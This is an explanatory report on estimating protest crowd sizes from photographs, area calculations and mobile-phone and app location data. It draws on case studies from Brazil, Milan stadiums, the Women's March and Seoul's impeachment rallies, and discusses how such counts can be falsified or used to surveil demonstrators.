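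Political pressure can also stop officials from publishing crowd estimates. After the Million Man March in Washington in 1995, organisers claimed 1.5 to 2 million people and the US Park Police estimated 400,000. The National Park Service then faced threats of legal action. Watson and Yip report that Boston University researchers estimated 870,000, with a margin of error of about 25%, which excludes both of the other figures. The Park Police no longer publish crowd estimates, which leaves one fewer official figure for checking exaggerated claims about later crowds in Washington.

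### Why a large lie is hard to keep up

Someone who wants to exaggerate a crowd tenfold has to deceive everyone else who can count it. Ortellado and colleagues printed their frames in the report, so a critic could count the heads in part of one photograph by hand and compare the result with the software's count. A critic could also match the buildings in the frames with a map to see whether the frames overlap or leave out a block. To defeat these checks, a forger would have to alter the published frames, make them consistent with footage from every other camera on the street, and still fit the crowd between buildings whose positions are public.

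The area check can show that a claimed crowd wouldn't fit in the space, even without photographs from the day or knowledge of how the claimant counted. *Ato pró-Bolsonaro reúne 37,6 mil apoiadores na Paulista* includes a headline in which a specialist calls it "physically impossible" that 2.1 million people attended a Lady Gaga concert in Rio.

Smaller exaggerations are much safer for an organiser. Another headline in the same collection puts the crowd at the 6 April 2025 rally at 59,900, a third more than the Monitor's 44,900. Even with a 12% margin of error on both counts, their ranges don't overlap. Analysts using largely the same images of Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration estimated the crowd at 1.8 million and about one million. An organiser who inflates a crowd by half can therefore point to honest disagreements of that size, but a tenfold exaggeration falls outside the range of any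 independent count.

These checks also take time because someone has to process the photographs, and people who saw the first figure may never see the correction. An exaggeration that goes uncorrected for one evening could influence a commander who must decide by morning, unless he sends an officer to measure how many blocks are full. With a map and perhaps twenty minutes, the officer could rule out the largest claims before any researcher published a count.

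### What a count leaves out

P2PNet marks a hired demonstrator's head the same way it marks anyone else's. Payments leave evidence in bank records, messages and court files, not in aerial photographs.

Drone photographs also can't show why people came, so the Monitor sent interviewers into the crowd. Agência Brasil's *Survey* (2024) reports answers from 575 people at the February 2024 rally. About 92% described themselves as right-wing, but they disagreed about intervention by the armed forces. 45% were against it and 12% couldn't answer, which leaves about 43% in favour, though some people may have hidden their views from the interviewers. A general who saw the photograph Bolsonaro wanted might have thought that 185,000 people were asking the army to act.

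Attendance is also a poor guide to how many people support a cause from home. After the small rally of June 2025, the government's leader in the lower house of Congress said that the far right had lost popular support. On 7 September 2026, 28,500 people came to the avenue, about 85% fewer than Jair Bolsonaro had drawn in 2024. Yet a poll that day of a possible presidential runoff put his son Flávio level with President Lula at 41% each.

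## Counting a crowd through phone data

Phone data can reveal a crowd that a drone can't photograph, such as one that gathers after dark or under trees. However, few people outside the phone companies can check the result, and a government can use the same data to find out who was there.

### What networks and apps record

A mobile network creates a call detail record when a customer makes or receives a call or text. The record includes the time and the mast the phone was using, as *Estimating Attendance From Cellular Network Data* (2015) explains. Mobile internet use also creates records. In the Italian data behind *Quantifying the differences in call detail records*, the network created a record when a connection started or ended, and after every 15 minutes or 5 megabytes while it was open.

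A marcher who doesn't use her phone for two hours may leave no such record, though smartphones often go online automatically to check for messages. Some phone companies therefore use signalling data, the routine exchanges that keep a phone connected to the network. According to the Seoul city government's manual for its real-time data (2026), the South Korean company KT collects this data at least every five minutes on average.

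A phone mast gives only a rough position. In Milan, Telecom Italia assigned its records to squares 235 metres wide. At four people per square metre, one square could hold about 220,000 people, so a whole rally might fall inside it along with neighbouring shops and flats.

Apps get a phone's location from the phone itself, usually by satellite, and it is often accurate to within a few metres outdoors. Many app makers sell this data to brokers, who combine it. App data is more precise than mast data but usually covers fewer people, because it includes only those who installed one of the apps and allowed it to access their location.

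### From phones to people

The basic estimate takes the number of phones above the normal level for that place and hour and scales it up to people:

N = (A − B) / (m × c)

where A is the number of one company's phones in the area, B the usual number, m the company's share of all phones, and c the share of people who carry a phone that is switched on.

Suppose a phone company detects 50,000 of its customers' phones around a square on a Saturday evening, compared with 10,000 on a normal Saturday. If the company has 40% of the market and 90% of people carry a working phone, the extra 40,000 phones give an estimate of 40,000 / (0.4 × 0.9), or about 111,000 people, though each input could be wrong.

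| What was different that evening | True crowd |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 111,000 |
| Shoppers stayed away, so only 2,000 of the phones belonged to non-protesters | 133,000 |
| The company had 50% of the phones in this crowd | 89,000 |
| Only 60% of the protesters carried a working phone | 167,000 |

A small protest in a busy place can go undetected in phone data. If the usual number of phones varies by 1,000 from one Saturday to the next, the estimate varies by about 2,800 people, which is enough to hide a demonstration of 2,000. The formula also estimates how many people were present at one time, not how many came during the day.

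### Football crowds in Milan and Rome

Researchers can test crowd estimates from phone data only where someone has counted the people another way. Football stadiums are well suited to this because spectators need tickets. *Quantifying crowd size with mobile phone and Twitter data* (Botta, Moat and Preis, 2015) compared phone and Twitter activity with attendance at ten matches in Milan's San Siro stadium in November and December 2013. It also covered Linate, one of the city's airports.

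The table shows the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in crowd size that a straight-line formula explains. A perfect fit would score 1.

| Activity | San Siro, 10 matches | Linate, 168 hours of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and texts | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Mobile internet | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Twitter | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Botta and colleagues then estimated the attendance at each match from internet activity, using a formula they had fitted to the other nine matches. The true figure was always inside the 95% prediction interval. Warwick Business School, where they worked, said the estimates were within 13% of the true attendance.

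The airport result was much weaker, but the test was also less reliable. Nobody had counted the passengers, so the researchers instead used the number of flights, taken from a timetable for a week in the following May. Phones were also active at night when there were no flights, and foreign passengers may have avoided using theirs because of roaming charges.

A city square resembles the airport more than the stadium, since people pass through it for many reasons and nobody counts them at a gate. The stadium formula also depended on nine earlier crowds of known size in the same place. An analyst rarely has such counts for a square where people are protesting for the first time in years.

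Phone companies seldom share their records, so *Measuring the size of a crowd using Instagram* (Botta, Moat and Preis, 2019) used public photographs to estimate attendance instead. It counted the users who posted from Milan's San Siro during 45 matches in 2014 and from Rome's Stadio Olimpico during 40. The counts tracked attendance less closely than phone data did, with an R² of 0.61 in Milan and 0.47 in Rome.

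Instagram was growing quickly, which changed the ratio of people to users within months. In Milan, each additional user corresponded to about 246 more spectators in the first half of the year but only 140 in the second. An analyst who kept using the first-half ratio would have badly overestimated the later crowds. When the researchers recalculated the formula before each match using the previous ten matches, the average error was about 17% in both cities.

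### The Women's March

Sobolev, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *News and Geolocated Social Media Accurately Measure Protest Size Variation*, studied real protests with app data from the broker SafeGraph. It covered more than 10 million people, or about 3% of Americans. On 21 January 2017, an estimated 4.77 million people joined 942 Women's March protests across the United States. The researchers identified protesters in five steps:

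1. Choose cities where the Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects reports of protests, had recorded one.
2. Exclude phones that seemed to be in vehicles.
3. Average each phone's position over half an hour and count it once.
4. Divide each city into squares 152 metres wide and keep the busiest 1%.
5. Count everyone in those squares as a protester.

This method doesn't subtract the phone activity of a normal Saturday. Every city has a busiest 1% of squares, so the same steps would wrongly identify a protest in a shopping district on any weekend. The method needs another source to establish that a protest took place.

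Sobolev and colleagues compared how protest size varied across 155 cities, after adjusting for population. News estimates were within one standard deviation of the phone estimates in 82% of cities. Two unrelated sets of estimates would come that close about half the time, so the agreement is better than chance but not especially close. Counting Twitter accounts that used phrases associated with the march worked about as well as news reports.

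The phone data did not establish how many people marched. The average count was 238 phones per city, and the average news estimate was about 10,500 people, or 44 people per phone. The largest phone count was 3,082 and the largest news estimate was 725,000, or about 235 people per phone if both describe the same march. The averages cover somewhat different cities, but a ratio that may vary this much is a poor basis for an exact total. Sobolev and colleagues also used the phone data as the standard for judging the other sources, so their study could not test the phone data itself.

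### Who was in the crowd

Phone data can also show where demonstrators came from. In *Using Location Data From Mobile Phones to Study Participation in Mass Protests*, Rotman and Shalev (2022) used it to follow a six-week protest campaign in Israel in 2011. They found that it improved estimates of the size and composition of large demonstrations, and showed when and where different social and political groups joined.

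An official may learn more from where the people in a crowd live than from how many there are. A crowd of 50,000 that includes many people from the government's strongest districts is more worrying for a ruler than a larger one from the usual opposition areas. But some people who live in those strong districts may not support the government themselves.

Companies now sell such analysis. The Israeli firm trendIT estimated that one Tel Aviv protest peaked at 280,000 people at 10:45 p.m., 39% of them city residents, according to Israel21c's *So, how many people turned out for the protest in Tel Aviv*. The article describes the 280,000 as people on the streets of Tel Aviv, so it is unclear whether the firm had subtracted those who would have been out that night anyway.

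### Seoul's impeachment rallies

South Korea's President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament overturned it within hours. Large rallies for and against him continued until the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Seoul already published hourly population estimates for small areas of the city, produced with the mobile carrier KT, so anyone could try to measure the crowds.

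A mapping project from the Center for Spatial Research (2025) did so for 16 Saturdays. It used news photographs to outline each protest, then took the estimated population of that area and subtracted the average for six ordinary Saturdays in early 2024. It estimated that 450,000 people attended the rally outside the National Assembly on 14 December, when parliament impeached Yoon. This figure is useful but rough, because it depends on where the project drew the edges of the crowd. The project is also inconsistent about whether this rally was the largest or the second largest.

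The Korea Times (2024) used the city's data to report that about a third of the crowd on 7 December were women in their 20s and 30s, while only about 8% were men of the same age. The newspaper put that crowd at 1 million and the one on 14 December at about 2 million, more than four times the mapping project's figure.

The figure of 1 million probably didn't come from phone data. It matches the organisers' claim in The Asia Business Daily's *1 Million vs 150,000*, which puts the police's unofficial estimate at 150,000. The organisers count everyone who came during the day, while the police multiply area by density. A reader who sees a total from the organisers beside percentages from a phone company could easily assume the phone company measured both.

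The city's manual covers a newer real-time service, not the hourly data used for the rallies, but it shows how much uncertainty can remain even in a well-run system. KT scales up its count to account for its market share and for phones that are switched off, and someone who walks from one mast's area to another within five minutes may be counted twice. SK Telecom makes its own estimate, which can differ from KT's for the same place. Phone company buildings also make some areas look more crowded than they are.

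The city combined both companies' figures for one Seoul station area and got an estimate of about 15,000 people in the early morning, when most of those present should be residents. About 12,000 people were registered there. The city judged the estimate close enough to use, although it is 25% too high if the register is right.

Subway passenger counts provide a separate check. They rose at stations near the rallies on protest days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Subway Data Around Major Impeachment Rally Sites*. But on the day of the court's ruling, some trains skipped crowded stations, so the counts can be too low when a crowd is largest.

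### Overloaded masts and missing phones

Phone networks can have the same problem. Bizhankook's *Even a brief disconnection causes public anxiety* reports that mobile internet at the rally on 7 December 2024 began failing at around 3 p.m. and was worst between 4 and 6 p.m. Calls broke up and messages arrived late, although the phone companies had brought in mobile masts.

If a count relies on calls and data sessions, failed connections could make the crowd seem to stop growing while people are still arriving. Botta and colleagues warned that limited network capacity might have affected their stadium data. The extra masts also complicate comparisons with ordinary days, when they weren't there.

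Congestion affects app data less because the phone records its position and the time and can send them later. Sobolev and colleagues found no sign that large gatherings had disrupted their data. But they counted vendors, police officers and curious passers-by as protesters, which probably inflated their figures slightly.

If a government blocks internet access but leaves the phone masts on, phones can stay connected to the masts, and the phone company can still detect them. A government that cuts off the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026, could therefore count a crowd while preventing protesters from sending out pictures of it. If it also switches off the masts, nobody gets mast data.

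### Who controls the count

Only the phone company can count the phones connected to its masts. In a power struggle, the company may answer to one of the factions. A minister could order it to publish a low figure, and an owner who had changed sides could publish a high one. If the company published nothing, outsiders wouldn't know whether the data was unfavourable or merely confidential.

The networks kept running during South Korea's few hours of martial law, but Ahn Jung-sang of Chung-Ang University told Bizhankook that the authorities could have blocked the core network under the pretext of controlling online media.

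Researchers depend on the owners of the data even in calm times. The French company Orange let them use call records from the Ivory Coast in 2012 and Senegal in 2014, but later ended the programme. Sobolev and colleagues planned to use people's walking routes to identify protesters, but dropped this step after the data provider raised concerns.

A commander who must decide by morning could get a count from phone data much sooner than one from photographs, since Seoul's real-time service has a delay of only about 15 minutes. He should still ask who sent the count, because the sender could have falsified it. Separate counts published by two rival companies offer some protection, unless the same ministry can give orders to both.

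### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert showed that a few phones can mislead a system that uses their locations. In a video covered by Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), he pulled a handcart of 99 phones through the streets, and Google Maps treated them as slow cars and showed a traffic jam. Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* describes how a clear street turned from green to red on the map, which could send drivers another way.

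Each phone had its own SIM card and Google account. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* reports that the trick worked only while Weckert kept moving, and that the jam vanished when a real car using Google Maps drove past. Android Authority reports that other people have repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones.

The phones and their locations were real, but Google Maps wrongly counted each phone as a separate driver. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps had shown a crowd of people as a traffic jam.

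Crowd estimates also assume a fixed ratio of people to phones, so each phone a forger adds raises the estimate more when the sample is smaller. In the invented example of a company with 40% of the market, each extra phone adds 2.8 people, so 99 phones would add about 275 people, and a forger would need 18,000 phones to invent 50,000. At the Women's March average of 44 people per phone, 99 phones would add about 4,400 people, and a forger would need about 1,100 phones to invent 50,000.

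Someone faking a crowd in app data may not need to go near the square. A modified phone can give its apps a false position, and software can imitate many phones at once. Estimates from social media are even easier to inflate. One hundred fake Instagram accounts posting pictures tagged at the stadium would have added about 13,900 spectators to the estimate, based on the ratio for Milan over all of 2014.

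Mast data is harder to falsify from a distance, because the network itself records which mast a phone is using. A forger could use SIM farms to create the connections, but would have to move the equipment within range of the right masts. An insider at the phone company could instead change the records.

| Method | What the forger needs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Send false locations to apps | Software and accounts, anywhere | No matching rise in mast data |
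| Bring extra phones to the square | A phone and SIM card for each | Phones that move together and never go home |
| Alter the phone company's records | An insider or a break-in | A rival company's count, subway data, photographs |
| Change the scaling factor | Control of the published estimate | The original number of phones |

The last method doesn't require altering the records. If the company in the example claimed a market share of 20% instead of 40%, its estimate would double from 111,000 to 222,000. An outsider who saw just the final figure could detect this only by checking whether that many people could fit in the square.

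### The danger to demonstrators

A security service can also use mast records to decide whom to arrest. The phone company has its customers' names. Researchers usually receive the data with a code in place of each name, but this offers limited protection. SK Telecom works out where its customers live from where their phones are between midnight and 6 a.m., and someone with similar data could follow a phone from a protest to its owner's home.

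Private buyers can get phone locations too. Sobolev and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the journalist Joseph Cox, who paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone.

Phone data can help the police even when it contains only totals and no individual records. *Characterizing, Modeling and Exploiting the Mobile Demand Footprint of Large Public Protests* (Zanella, Madariaga et al., 2024) used aggregate data on app use from a French network during the 2023 strikes over pension reform to estimate how attendance changed over time, trace the marches, find smaller alternative routes and see how people dispersed. Police who had this information in real time could block those routes.

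Bystanders are at risk as well. Counting a waiter or a commuter as a protester barely changes a total of 100,000, but it could lead to his arrest if the police use the same data as a list of suspects. Comparing data from several protests would remove many of these people from the list, but it would also make regular demonstrators easier to identify.

People can protect themselves by leaving their phones at home, which makes the crowd look smaller. Phone data is therefore likely to underestimate protests most where people have the strongest reasons to fear arrest. Officers planning to defect have even more to fear, because a phone company could see that several commanders' phones had spent an evening in the same place. If they leave their phones in the barracks, the records will show them at their posts.
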